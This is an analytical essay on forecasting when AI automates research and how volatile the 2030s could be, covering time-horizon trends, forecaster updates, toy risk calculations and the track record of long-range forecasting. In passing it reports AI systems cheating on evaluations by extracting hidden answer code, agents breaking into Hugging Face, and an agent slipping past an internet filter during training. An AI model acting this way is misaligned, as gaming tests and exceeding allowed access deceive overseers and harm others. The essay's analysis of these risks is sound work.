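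Aschenbrenner's political predictions have done worse than his technological ones. In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Dubach checked the predictions in May 2026 and found most of those about technology and infrastructure on track. But Congress had not spent trillions on AI, the leading laboratories had not merged, and there was no coordinated coalition of democracies. If superintelligence arrives on Aschenbrenner's schedule, it will probably arrive without the government project he expected to manage it.

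### From hours to months

METR's time horizon, the length of task a model completes half the time, is the most common basis for forecasting what comes next. Chan and colleagues note that it doubled about every seven months at first and has doubled about every three months since 2024. They calculate that if the recent trend continues, AI will be able to complete months-long research projects by mid-2028.

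The date depends on the required success rate as well as the trend. Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 4 hours and 49 minutes at 50 per cent success but only 27 minutes at 80 per cent, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. A company would hardly consider three-month projects automated if the AI failed at one in five of them, let alone half.

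Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the trend misleads people about real work too. OpenAI and Google have published AI's success rates on their internal tasks. From these, Naam calculates that AI succeeds 80 per cent of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment in AI's favour, and about nine minutes at Google. On METR's benchmark, Claude Mythos Preview succeeds at the same rate on tasks of about four hours.

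The table shows when each starting point would lead to projects of three working months, or 480 hours. It includes a four-month column because several forecasters now think the doubling time is closer to four months than three.

| Starting point | Doubling every 3 months | Every 4 months | Every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark, 50% success: 16 hours in March 2026 | mid-2027 | late 2027 | early 2029 |
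| Benchmark, 80% success: 4 hours in March 2026 | late 2027 | mid-2028 | early 2030 |
| OpenAI's own tasks, 80% success: 16 minutes in October 2026 | mid-2029 | mid-2030 | early 2033 |

Naam's correction is large, but at a four-month doubling time it delays the date by only about two years, from mid-2028 to mid-2030. More importantly, he claims that the horizon on OpenAI's tasks grew much more slowly from June to October than it would have on the benchmark trend. If that continues, even the date in the last row is too early. But four months is a short period, and employees probably give AI harder tasks as it improves, which would hide some of the progress.

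METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its older set of tasks, and the first row of the table starts at 16 hours. Cheating by models also makes time horizons harder to measure. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested in the same setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The measured time horizon depended heavily on how METR treated such attempts.

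In November METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks, an update published as *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Models did worse where the work required judgement. They designed new AI evaluations for METR, but its staff judged none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Choosing what to study is a large part of a three-month research project, so a model could pass METR's long programming tasks without being able to run such a project.

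### Forecasts at the end of 2026

The AI Futures Project has changed its dates several times. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because of new data on time horizons. He also lowered his estimate of the 80 per cent time horizon an Automated Coder would need, from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. The lower estimate is a judgement about what the data mean, and others could reasonably judge differently.

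In August Kokotajlo gave a 50 per cent chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029. After METR published its assessment of Anthropic, the whole team moved its forecast to 2027. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) also gives a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down much.

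They tried several methods, which gave dates for the Superhuman AI Researcher from February 2027 to mid-2028. Several of these methods start from METR's estimate for Anthropic, so the agreement between them is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent. Their own model had predicted less than a 4 per cent chance of such a large speed-up by November, so they kept only the simulated futures that matched METR's estimate. They admit that they don't yet know why the model was wrong.

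Others moved in the same direction but not as far. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50 per cent and worries that people are overreacting to METR's assessment. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, OpenAI aims to build by March 2028 an AI researcher that can advance deep learning and alignment. The company attaches no probability to this target.

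In July 2026, users of the forecasting website Metaculus expected "weakly general AI" in August 2028 and the "first general AI system" in October 2032. The easier of the site's two main questions requires one system to pass a version of the Turing test, do well on a school mathematics exam and learn an old video game. The harder one also requires the system to assemble a model car, so it needs good robots.

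In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the Forecasting Research Institute reported median dates for the arrival of AGI of 2050 from its panel of experts and 2047 from superforecasters, people with excellent records on earlier questions. The institute sets a high bar for AGI, which must outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. Both dates are conditional on AGI arriving before 2100, which the median expert gave an 80 per cent chance. The experts' forecasts therefore imply about a 40 per cent chance of AGI by 2050 (half of 80 per cent), so they think AGI becomes more likely than not only after 2050.

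### How much is definition?

Metaculus forecasts for the arrival of AGI differ by four years depending on the definition, although the two groups of forecasters are probably similar. That gap is enough to move a forecast from before 2030 to after it. Someone who cites the date for the easier definition and someone who cites the date for the harder one may not disagree about anything.

Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project expect AI to beat *top* experts at virtually all tasks some twenty years before the Forecasting Research Institute's panel expects it to beat a 90th-percentile professional. The first milestone is more demanding, so definitions can't explain the gap. Part of the gap comes from timing, since the institute surveyed its panel in April and May, before METR's assessment. Most of it appears to be a real disagreement about whether fast progress on well-specified tasks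 will carry over to messy ones, and whether automation will keep speeding up research.

### How much of each forecast falls between 2028 and 2034

A simple calculation shows what these two forecasts imply for the years around 2030. Let *t* be the number of years from the start of 2027 until AI can do nearly all white-collar work, ignoring the difference between the two forecasts' definitions. Assume *t* is lognormal, meaning its logarithm follows a bell curve. This rules out dates before 2027 and allows for very late ones.

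For the late forecast, the institute's figures give a 40 per cent chance before 2050 (*t* = 23) and 80 per cent before 2100 (*t* = 73). On a standard bell curve, those probabilities lie 0.25 standard deviations below the middle and 0.84 above it. If μ is the average of ln *t* and σ its standard deviation, then

(ln 23 − μ)/σ = −0.25 and (ln 73 − μ)/σ = 0.84

which gives μ = 3.40 and σ = 1.05. The median is e<sup>3.40</sup>, or about 30 years, so without the condition the experts' date is around 2057.

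The early forecast uses the middle of the AI Futures Project's range, a 50 per cent chance before 2028, which sets the median of *t* at 1. The project doesn't give a spread that fits this exercise, so the same σ of 1.05 is assumed. That leaves a one-in-ten chance of a date after late 2030.

The upheaval may start some time after the AI arrives. The lower half of the table uses a two-year delay, which is a guess. Cyberattacks could come sooner, and by Binder's estimate an industrial explosion would take longer.

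| | Before 2028 | 2028–2034 | After 2034 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI arrives, early forecast | 50% | 48% | 2% |
| AI arrives, late forecast | under 1% | 10% | 90% |
| Upheaval starts, early forecast | 0% | 96% | 4% |
| Upheaval starts, late forecast | 0% | 6% | 94% |

With the two-year lag, the early forecast puts the median date for the start of an upheaval at the beginning of 2030, which is Aschenbrenner's date. Under the late forecast, an upheaval is unlikely to start around then. Someone who trusted the two forecasts equally would see a 51 per cent chance that any upheaval starts between 2028 and 2034. These figures assume that AI of this kind causes an upheaval, and don't measure how likely that is.

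The late forecast probably deserves less trust than the early one. It is older, and most forecasters have underestimated AI over the past 18 months, as Todd argues in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). But the early forecast moved by more than a year between August and November, largely because of one heavily redacted document, and it could move back just as easily.

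### What a deliberate slowdown would change

Companies slowed down briefly in 2026. After its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI paused some training of its latest models for two weeks in August and kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run (training by trial and error) on hold until 28 August. Anthropic paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks. On 20 September, an OpenAI agent got past an internet filter during training and consulted an outside chatbot. OpenAI then paused all other training and testing in which its most capable models used tools, the Press Trust of India reported. It also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, according to Reuters.

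These pauses hardly affect the dates. OpenAI and Anthropic both paused to repair their safeguards and meant to carry on afterwards. By December OpenAI had released a newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra, which Mowshowitz's *AI #197* calls the latest frontier model. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic finished training one unreleased model in August or September and another in September or October.

On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged the industry to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models" in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed placing outside evaluators inside the companies, coordinating the pace across the industry, and then cooperating globally. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported the call, while President Trump and Jensen Huang, who runs the chip company Nvidia, opposed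 it. Amodei has since published a second part on the legislation he wants.

Each company has good reasons to wait for the others to slow down first. A company that slowed down alone would lose customers and perhaps its lead, and Anthropic now has public shareholders to answer to. Companies would also need to agree on what to measure. OpenAI has suggested tracking how well its base models predict text. Chan and colleagues propose that governments consider limiting how much capabilities may increase in a given period, and prepare tools to verify that companies comply.

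The American government has so far refused to slow AI down. The Associated Press reported that Trump said in September that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that his administration has encouraged companies to police themselves on safety. The accord that six of them signed at the White House on 29 September is voluntary.

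If governments did impose a short delay, the upheaval would still fall in much the same period. Adding three years to the early forecast moves the median start of the upheaval from 2030 to 2033 but leaves 85 per cent of it between 2028 and 2034. A ten-year delay would move all of it past 2034. A limit on speed could do more than a delay of the same length, because it would also spread the changes over more years and give institutions longer to respond to each one. A pause with no speed limit afterwards might only postpone the same explosion, and by then companies would have more chips to run it on.

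## What a forecast of the 2030s would have to contain

A forecaster of the 2030s first has to choose outcomes that somebody can check. Knowing when an upheaval will start isn't enough to know how it will unfold, so the forecast also has to estimate how fast AI improves after the start, how long industry and armies take to adopt it, who has access to it, whether it helps attackers or defenders more, and how governments and companies respond. It also has to account for how one disaster can make another more or less likely.

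### Outcomes that somebody can check

A forecast of the 2030s would have to be specific enough to be proved wrong, which "the 2030s will be volatile" is not. One question it could answer, based on measures of past upheavals, is whether deaths in any year of the decade will exceed the normal number by 0.5 per cent of the world's population. That was roughly the annual death rate of the Second World War, and today it would mean about 42 million extra deaths. Another is whether world output will grow over the decade by more than 4.7 per cent a year, the record pace set in 1960–75.

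These questions also need an agreed source for the answer. Countries reported 5.4 million deaths from COVID-19 in 2020 and 2021, but the World Health Organization estimated 14.9 million excess deaths. A forecast of more than 10 million deaths would have been correct only by the second count.

A count of deaths from all causes includes disasters that nobody thought of. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* lists ten "grand challenges", including races for resources in space and the rights of digital beings, and the last is "unknown unknowns". Nobody can write a question about an unknown danger, but if it killed enough people, it would show up in the total. A seizure of power might kill very few people, so it needs its own question, such as whether a named democracy will miss a scheduled national election.

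More detail makes a forecast easier to check but less likely to come true. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project describes this trade-off in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview about the project's detailed scenario of an intelligence explosion. If a scenario has ten steps, each 80 per cent likely given the ones before it, the whole scenario has an 11 per cent chance of happening. It can still be useful as a hypothesis, because readers can see where events depart from it.

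### From the first speed-up to the damage

A forecast has to define the start as well as date it. Tom Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, considers defining it by economic growth, which is easy to measure but might barely change while AI became far more capable. He prefers to use the share of cognitive tasks that AI could readily take over, counting only tasks for which there are enough chips to run the AI. This measure is closer to what matters, but nobody publishes it.

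Forecasts of the start differ by decades, and one guess in a model can account for much of the difference. According to METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), changing a single parameter in the AI Futures Project's model can move the predicted date for the full automation of coding from 2028 to 2049. The parameter controls whether each doubling of the time horizon comes sooner than the last. The METR note suggests that directly measuring how much AI speeds up real work would narrow the range. Daniel Kokotajlo, who helped build the model, has asked for a good study of this kind every six months. METR's assessment of Anthropic is a first step, but it covers only one company at one time.

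How fast AI would improve after coding is fully automated is even less certain. In AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), Lifland gave a 30 per cent chance that superintelligence would follow in less than a year, and a 60 per cent chance that it would follow in less than three. His model gave 26 and 43 per cent, and he raised both figures mainly because it leaves out automated chip-making and the wider economy. Forecasters lack data on the returns to research effort inside the leading companies, the length of the shortest useful round of improvement, and how much computing power experiments will need as models grow.

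Armies have adopted new weapons much faster in war than in peace. The United States chose its design for the F-35 fighter in 2001 and declared the first squadron ready for combat in 2015. Ukraine made more than a million drones in 2024, compared with a few thousand in 2022. A forecaster who relied on the F-35 example would expect AI to change few armies before 2040, while one who relied on Ukraine's drones would expect it to change them within two or three years of a war starting. It would help to know how many AI-controlled weapons states have and what those weapons are allowed to do without a human order, but governments keep most of this information secret.

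Access could widen quickly. Chan and colleagues cite an estimate that openly available models trail the best closed ones by about four months, but it compares only models the public knows about. Companies use their best systems internally first, and during an explosion a four-month-old system could be far behind the one in the laboratory. Outsiders don't know how long companies hold back their strongest models or how well they protect them from theft.

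A single estimate of whether AI favours attack or defence would leave out the order in which particular abilities arrive. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) give the example of AI becoming able to predict when and how malicious people might attack before it can help them make weapons, which would give defenders an advantage at every later stage. They also suspect that safety research is harder to speed up than other AI research because its results are harder to measure, particularly if a system hides its misbehaviour. To estimate the balance between attack and defence, forecasters would need repeated laboratory trials with current models, and records of how long organisations take to install software patches.

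Government responses are the hardest part to estimate from data. The pauses of 2026 show that companies will stop training for a few weeks after an accident, but no government has yet faced a rival in the middle of an intelligence explosion. The UK government's *AI Scenarios 2030* leaves out any British policy response so that officials can test policies against its five scenarios. This is sensible for planning, but it means none of the five is a forecast of what will happen in Britain.

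Role-playing exercises are one substitute for experience. The AI Futures Project runs exercises that begin at the point where AI 2027 predicts governments will start considering extreme moves. Most end with superintelligence. All include cyberattacks, some include an invasion of Taiwan, and a few escalate to a world war. These frequencies aren't probabilities, because the organisers choose the starting point and the players don't face the real consequences of their decisions. The exercises are better evidence about which decisions people would face than about what they would decide.

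### A calculation with invented numbers

Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 40 per cent chance that an intelligence explosion starts by 2032, and a 50 per cent chance that it is fast if it does. A fast explosion then brings a 5 per cent chance of each of four disasters: a war between great powers, an engineered epidemic, a seizure of power in a major country, and a loss of control over AI.

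The chance of a fast onset is 0.4 × 0.5, or 20 per cent. If the four disasters are independent, the chance of at least one after a fast onset is

1 − 0.95<sup>4</sup> = 18.5%

and the overall chance is 0.2 × 18.5, or 3.7 per cent. If the disasters always occur together, the chance of at least one is only 5 per cent after a fast onset, or 1 per cent overall. But then all four happen. With independent disasters, the chance of all four after a fast onset is 0.05<sup>4</sup>, or one in 160,000, compared with one in 20 if they always come together. Linking the risks therefore makes a disaster of some kind less likely and the worst case 8,000 times more likely.

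In reality, the disasters would be less tightly linked. An epidemic could help a president seize power, as in the earlier scenario, but a small loss of control could also frighten governments into precautions that prevent the other three disasters. If one disaster always prevented the rest, the chance of at least one would rise to 20 per cent after a fast onset, or 4 per cent overall.

The table changes one input at a time and keeps the others at their original values. Disasters are independent unless stated otherwise. The range for onset comes from the previous section's late and early forecasts, applied to the end of 2032. The range for speed uses Lifland's probabilities for less than one year and less than three years. The range for each disaster is also invented.

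| Input | Range | Overall chance of at least one disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Onset by 2032 | 6% to 96% | 0.6% to 8.9% |
| Fast, given onset | 30% to 60% | 2.2% to 4.5% |
| Each disaster, given a fast onset | 1% to 20% | 0.8% to 11.8% |
| Links between disasters | always together to independent | 1.0% to 3.7% |

The chance of each disaster changes the answer most, by 11 percentage points, and has the least evidence behind it of any input. The chance of onset has nearly as large an effect, and in relative terms the two effects are almost equal. By 2033 people will probably know whether an explosion has started, but they may still not know how likely it was to cause a war, because even a peaceful outcome would be weak evidence about a 5 per cent risk.

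The inputs also depend on each other. In the AI Futures Project's simulations, early automation tends to go with a fast takeoff. Someone who raised the chance of onset to 96 per cent might therefore also raise the chance of a fast takeoff to 60 per cent, which would bring the total to 10.7 per cent. Kokotajlo isn't sure the link is real, because a later explosion would have many more chips to run on and so might be faster.

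A larger omission is that the calculation counts no disasters in the 80 per cent of futures without a fast onset. Without considering AI, Clauset puts the chance of a war on the scale of the Second World War at 5 to 6 per cent per decade, already higher than the calculation's total of 3.7 per cent. If each of the four disasters had only a 2 per cent chance in those other futures, they would add 6.2 percentage points to the total, more than the fast explosions do. A forecast that covered only the intelligence explosion could therefore miss most of the danger.

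### Models without wars or elections

Economists and forecasters have built detailed models of the first few inputs. Davidson's Full Takeoff Model estimates the time between AI that could readily automate 20 per cent of cognitive tasks and AI that could automate all of them. Its central quantity is *effective compute*, the computing power used to train a system multiplied by the quality of the algorithms. Davidson guesses that full automation needs 10,000 times as much effective compute as 20 per cent automation, though he thinks anything from 10 to 100 million times is plausible.

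The model then calculates how long improvements in spending, chips and algorithms would take to close that gap. If effective compute roughly tripled each year, it would take eight years. Modelling human investment more carefully lengthens this to about 12 years, and adding AI's own contribution to research shortens it to about five. Running the model with many combinations of inputs gives a median of three years, with a tenth of the simulations finishing within about ten months and a tenth taking more than 12 years. The model ignores delays in deploying AI, so it describes what AI could take over, which may be much more than it has taken over by then.

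Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) connects a similar account of AI progress to the world economy. Users set inputs such as the returns to research, the cost of expanding chip production quickly, and how easily AI can replace workers. The model converts investment into effective compute, compute into automated tasks, and automated tasks into economic output, some of which pays for more AI. It projects world output, consumption, investment and the share of tasks automated for each year.

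To keep the calculation manageable, Epoch AI assumes that a single benevolent planner makes every investment decision in the world. The model has no rival companies and can't produce wages or interest rates. Displaced workers either move smoothly to other tasks or never work again. Leaving out shortages of training data could make automation arrive too early in the model, while leaving out AI's effect on other sciences could make growth too slow.

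The AI Futures Model extrapolates METR's time horizons, adjusts them for changes in computing power and staff, and adds an estimate of *research taste*, the skill of choosing and interpreting experiments. It produces dates for milestones from automated coding to superintelligence. The AI Futures Project says that some of the inputs rest on data and the rest are "intuitive guesses". When the group rebuilt the model in 2025, its median date for automated coding became three to five years later, more because of changes to the modelling than because of new evidence. The structure of such a model therefore deserves at least as much scrutiny as its numbers.

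None of these models contains a war, a coup or an election, though users can impose some political events by hand. In *GATE*, for example, they can cap the size of training runs or tax chips, and they could imitate a blockade of Taiwan by making chip production much harder to expand. But they have to decide when the blockade happens and how bad it is. The model can't represent rapid AI progress making a blockade more likely, which is the connection that a forecast of volatility needs most.

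Davidson's model can estimate when world output might grow by 30 per cent a year but, as he acknowledges, it can't predict when AI will become superhuman at persuasion or whether it will escape control. Adding politics to the model wouldn't solve this problem without evidence about how governments respond to sudden AI progress. For now, a better approach is to use the models to estimate the timing and speed of AI progress, then estimate the chance of war separately for slow, medium and fast progress.

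### Data inside the companies

AI companies hold much of the missing evidence on the start and speed of an explosion. Chan, Padarath and colleagues propose 14 measurements of how far AI has taken over AI research and how this affects human oversight. Outsiders can run some of the tests and roughly estimate staff numbers and computing use from public sources, but they need the companies' help to get accurate figures for the indicators in the table.

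| Indicator | What forecasters could learn |
|---|---|
| Division of computing power between research activities | Whether AI researchers are using a growing share of it |
| Computing costs as a share of research spending | Whether machines are replacing staff |
| Number, seniority and performance of human researchers | Whether companies still need people, and have enough to supervise AI |
| How researchers spend their time | Whether they have moved from doing research to checking it |
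| AI's part in decisions about research, training and release | Whether people still make the important choices |
| Actions that AI may take without human approval | How much autonomy companies allow |
| Defects in AI-produced work, by amount of human checking | Whether checking is keeping up |
| Attempts by AI to sabotage research or hide misbehaviour | Whether the need for oversight is growing |

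A single indicator can be misleading. For example, a company might employ fewer researchers because AI has replaced them or because it has run short of money. If AI took a larger part in major decisions while defects in its work increased, that would be much more worrying than either change alone.

In their later paper on the intelligence explosion, Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring standardised reports from companies. Estimating the returns to research effort would require data on how companies divide spending between people, computing power for experiments, and computing power for AI that does research. To detect the start of an explosion, Chan and colleagues would track AI's share of research contributions and how fast algorithms improve. Existing reporting laws either don't adequately cover AI research inside companies or don't specify which indicators to report.

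Some of these figures would help competitors, so Chan, Padarath and colleagues suggest that governments could collect them in confidence and perhaps combine them across the industry. Industry totals would protect trade secrets, but they could also hide one company getting far ahead of the others, which matters more to the risk of a coup or a war than the industry average. A government could keep each company's figures and publish only the totals, but then the best forecasts would also be secret and outsiders couldn't check them.

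Better data won't help much unless somebody decides in advance what to do with them. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) notes that companies have begun to report some of these measurements but haven't proposed levels at which they would limit automation. Defect counts also arrive late, since a company can count a defect only after finding it. During a fast explosion, a quarterly report might describe AI systems the company had already replaced several times.

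### When people believe the forecast

A forecast about people can change what they do, and so make itself true or false. In 1948 the sociologist Robert Merton gave the example of a solvent bank that fails because depositors believe a rumour that it is about to fail. A widely believed forecast of superintelligence by 2030 might lead investors to pay for the chips that bring it about, or lead a rival government to attack first. But it could also lead governments to slow AI down, and the forecast would then turn out wrong because they had acted on it.

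*GATE* has an optional version that captures how beliefs about AI affect investment. The planner doesn't know at first whether AI will be able to do every task or will stall part of the way there, and it adjusts its investment as it learns from the progress of automation. Doubt leads it to invest less and later, which delays automation even though full automation is possible in the model. Belief in AGI therefore helps to bring AGI forward. However, the planner has no rivals, so the model leaves out the most dangerous reactions, which are those of frightened rivals.

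A forecaster can try to allow for the reaction. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the chance of a disaster is 20 per cent if nobody publishes a forecast, and that each percentage point in a published forecast leads to precautions that remove half a point of real risk. If the forecaster publishes 20 per cent, the risk falls to 10 per cent and the forecast is wrong. The forecast *p* that stays correct after publication satisfies

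p = 20 − 0.5p

which gives 13.3 per cent. If publication instead made governments race, and each point in the forecast added half a point of risk, the consistent forecast would be 40 per cent.

The economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani showed in 1954 that such a self-consistent forecast exists when people's response changes smoothly with the forecast. Governments often don't respond smoothly. For example, a government might take precautions only if the forecast risk was 15 per cent or higher. If those precautions cut the risk from 20 per cent to 5, no published forecast would be correct, because the risk would be 20 per cent after any forecast below 15 and 5 per cent after any other.

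Nobody knows how strongly governments would react to a forecast about AI. Forecasters can avoid part of the problem by giving probabilities under different policies, such as the chance of an engineered epidemic with and without compulsory checks on DNA orders. These conditional forecasts remain useful if a government acts on them, but people can later check only the forecast for the policy the government chose.

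### After superintelligence

The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge argued in a 1993 essay on the "technological singularity" that people can't foresee what happens after the creation of intelligence greater than their own. He wrote that science fiction writers had noticed this problem first, because their careful extrapolations of technology kept ending at "an opaque wall across the future". He said he would be surprised if such intelligence were created before 2005 or after 2030.

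Vinge's limit rests on the argument that anyone who could reliably predict a superintelligence's plans would have to be able to think of those plans. This is a good argument against predicting its methods, but a weaker one against predicting results. A beginner can't predict a strong chess program's moves but can predict that it will win, because the beginner knows its goal. If people knew a superintelligence's aims, they could forecast some of what it would achieve without knowing how. The limit therefore most affects forecasts of loss of control, where people may not know the aims either.

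Vinge's singularity also differs from a mathematical singularity, in which an equation predicts infinite progress at a definite date. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Toby Ord treats a mathematical singularity as physicists often do, as a sign that the model must break down before that date and that something it leaves out will take over. The model could still be accurate over a huge range of progress beforehand. An infinity in the equation doesn't show that the events themselves are unforeseeable.

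Vinge's limit would cover nearly all of the 2030s if superintelligence arrived in 2030. If the late forecast is right, the decade will probably end before superintelligence arrives, and ordinary forecasting will apply to its wars, epidemics and financial crises.

Some things should remain predictable even after a superintelligence exists, because it would still have to obey physics. Epoch AI cites a calculation that delays in moving data between chips could severely limit training runs at somewhere between 10<sup>28</sup> and 10<sup>31</sup> arithmetic operations. The largest training runs have grown about 4.5-fold a year since 2010. At that rate, the thousandfold uncertainty about where the limit lies means only about four and a half years of uncertainty about when training runs would reach it. A different training method could avoid this limit, but it would still need energy and produce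 heat.

Construction times are predictable over shorter periods. The Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC started building its first factory in Arizona in 2021 and began mass production in late 2024. At that pace, a forecaster at the end of 2029 could count most of the chip factories that would be running three years later. Robots might eventually build factories faster, but building the robots would also take time. The United States will also hold presidential elections in 2032 and 2036 unless something has gone badly wrong.

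Incentives are a less precise guide. Many companies and governments will very likely still resist slowing down alone, but knowing that helps much less in predicting what they will do in a crisis. In October 1962, neither Kennedy nor the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, wanted a nuclear war, but they still came close to one.

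## How well existing forecasting methods work

There has never been an intelligence explosion to test forecasts against, so people can judge forecasting methods only by their accuracy on easier questions. Most of those questions were about the following year or two, and very few were about the following decade.

### Political experts over 25 years

The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent some twenty years collecting forecasts from political experts. The experts in his 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment* did better than chance but struggled to beat people from other fields. On changes of leader or policy, they had trouble beating a simple extrapolation of how often such changes had happened before. Long Now, a foundation that promotes long-term thinking, summed up the book as showing that pundits predict no better than a "dart-throwing chimp", but Tetlock thinks reviewers exaggerated how badly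 the experts did. The book's main forecasts extended at most five years ahead, so it couldn't show that longer forecasts are hopeless.

A few of Tetlock's forecasters also answered questions about the next 25 years. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024), in *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*, scored the answers after the last period ended in 2022. In 1988 and 1997, the forecasters estimated the chance that each of about twenty countries would test and declare a nuclear weapon within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997, they also answered 40 questions about whether borders would change or regions would secede.

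The study used the Brier score, which is the square of the difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). Lower scores are better. A forecast of 90 per cent scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't. The last column of the table is calculated from how often changes occurred.

| Questions | Specialists | Other forecasters | Always forecasting no change |
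|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 0.034 | 0.057 | about 0.08 |
| Borders and secession | 0.097 | 0.092 | about 0.15 |

Specialists in nuclear weapons clearly forecast better than everyone else, but specialists in borders had no advantage. As forecasts extended further into the future, errors about borders also grew two and a half times as fast as errors about nuclear weapons.

This is the best evidence there is for long-range political forecasting, but it is fragile. Only 4 of the 13 forecasters in 1988 and 11 of the 34 in 1997 were nuclear specialists. The forecasters rushed through the questions in about an hour, on a scale with steps of ten percentage points, and 65 per cent of their answers were zero. Only India, Pakistan and North Korea became declared nuclear powers, so the specialists' success depends on three countries. Tetlock and colleagues also found that an Iranian bomb before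 2022 would have increased the specialists' lead, while a nuclear war would have wiped it out.

The study is only mildly encouraging about forecasting the 2030s, because Tetlock and colleagues deliberately chose things that change rarely and for fairly well-understood reasons. A nuclear weapons programme, for example, takes years and needs large plants that spies can look for. If technology advanced ten times as fast as it does now, a five-year forecast would have to cover as much technological change as a fifty-year forecast does today, and nobody has shown any skill at forecasting fifty years ahead.

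People also tend to get the arithmetic of long forecasts wrong. A risk of 1 per cent a year becomes 9.6 per cent over a decade and 63.4 per cent over a century, if the years are independent. People often give nearly the same estimate for the longer period as for the shorter one. Someone who thinks the annual risk of a great-power war is small may therefore underestimate the risk for the whole of the 2030s.

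Better evidence is scarce because few old forecasts can be scored. Luke Muehlhauser reviewed the problem in 2019 in *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be*, written for Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). Many of the forecasts were too vague to mark right or wrong. Others were precise, but the figures needed to check them were secret, unreliable or no longer collected. An upheaval would make reliable figures even scarcer, as the world wars did.

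One of his examples is a 1980 forecast that world population would grow from 4.1 billion in 1975 to 6.35 billion in 2000. The actual figure was a little over 6.1 billion, so the forecast was about 3 per cent too high. But population is another slow variable. Most of the women who would have children in the 1990s had already been born when the forecast was made.

### Tournaments and panels

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which Tetlock helped to found, held a tournament on threats to humanity. Eighty experts and 89 superforecasters spent months making forecasts and trying to persuade one another. The median expert put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 6 per cent and the median superforecaster at 1 per cent. For extinction caused by AI, the medians were 3 per cent and 0.38 per cent. Debate barely narrowed the gap between the two groups.

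Nobody can score those answers yet, but some of the tournament's short-term questions have been settled. The experts' median date for AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad was 2030, and the superforecasters' was 2035. AI systems reached gold-medal standard in July 2025. Both dates were too late, and the superforecasters, who have the better general record, were further off. The institute found no clear relationship between participants' accuracy on the short-term questions and their views on long-run risk, so this result doesn't show that the experts are right about extinction.

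*The promises and pitfalls of long term forecasting*, a forum post, says that answers in long-range tournaments "read more like opinion polls" than forecasts. That is a bit harsh, because tournament participants, unlike poll respondents, have to defend their numbers for months against someone who disagrees. But it is partly fair, because superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that were settled soon afterwards, and no comparable record supports a figure of 0.38 per cent for 2100.

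The institute's 2026 panel, whose median date for AGI was 2050, has a similar weakness. The institute has said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating AI progress. Nobody knows how much earlier to make the panel's dates to correct for this, and forecasters don't always err in the same direction. In a survey about 2025, forecasters expected AI to score 88 per cent on a benchmark of real software repairs by the end of the year, but the best score was 81. The same forecasters underestimated the leading companies' revenue by about half.

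Even perfect forecasts of benchmark scores wouldn't be enough to predict when AGI will arrive. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* points out that someone can expect scores to rise quickly but AGI to arrive late if they think the tests measure little that matters. Forecasting panels are still useful as a record of what informed people believed and when they changed their minds. They would be more useful if the same people also forecast events a year or two ahead that would distinguish fast change in the 2030s from slow change.

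### How AI 2027 has done

A written scenario describes one possible future in detail, usually month by month. The best-known one about AI is *AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and three co-authors published in April 2025. It follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, from unreliable AI assistants in 2025 to AI that surpasses all humans at all tasks by the end of 2027. The team wrote one period at a time until they reached an ending, then discarded the draft and started over. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. After finishing the first ending, they wrote a second, more hopeful one.

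The title of AI 2027 misled many readers. Its co-authors considered 2027 the single most likely year for AGI, but their median forecasts were somewhat later. Lifland told AXRP that the scenario's timeline had been close to Kokotajlo's median when they started writing, so Kokotajlo's median moved later while they were working on it.

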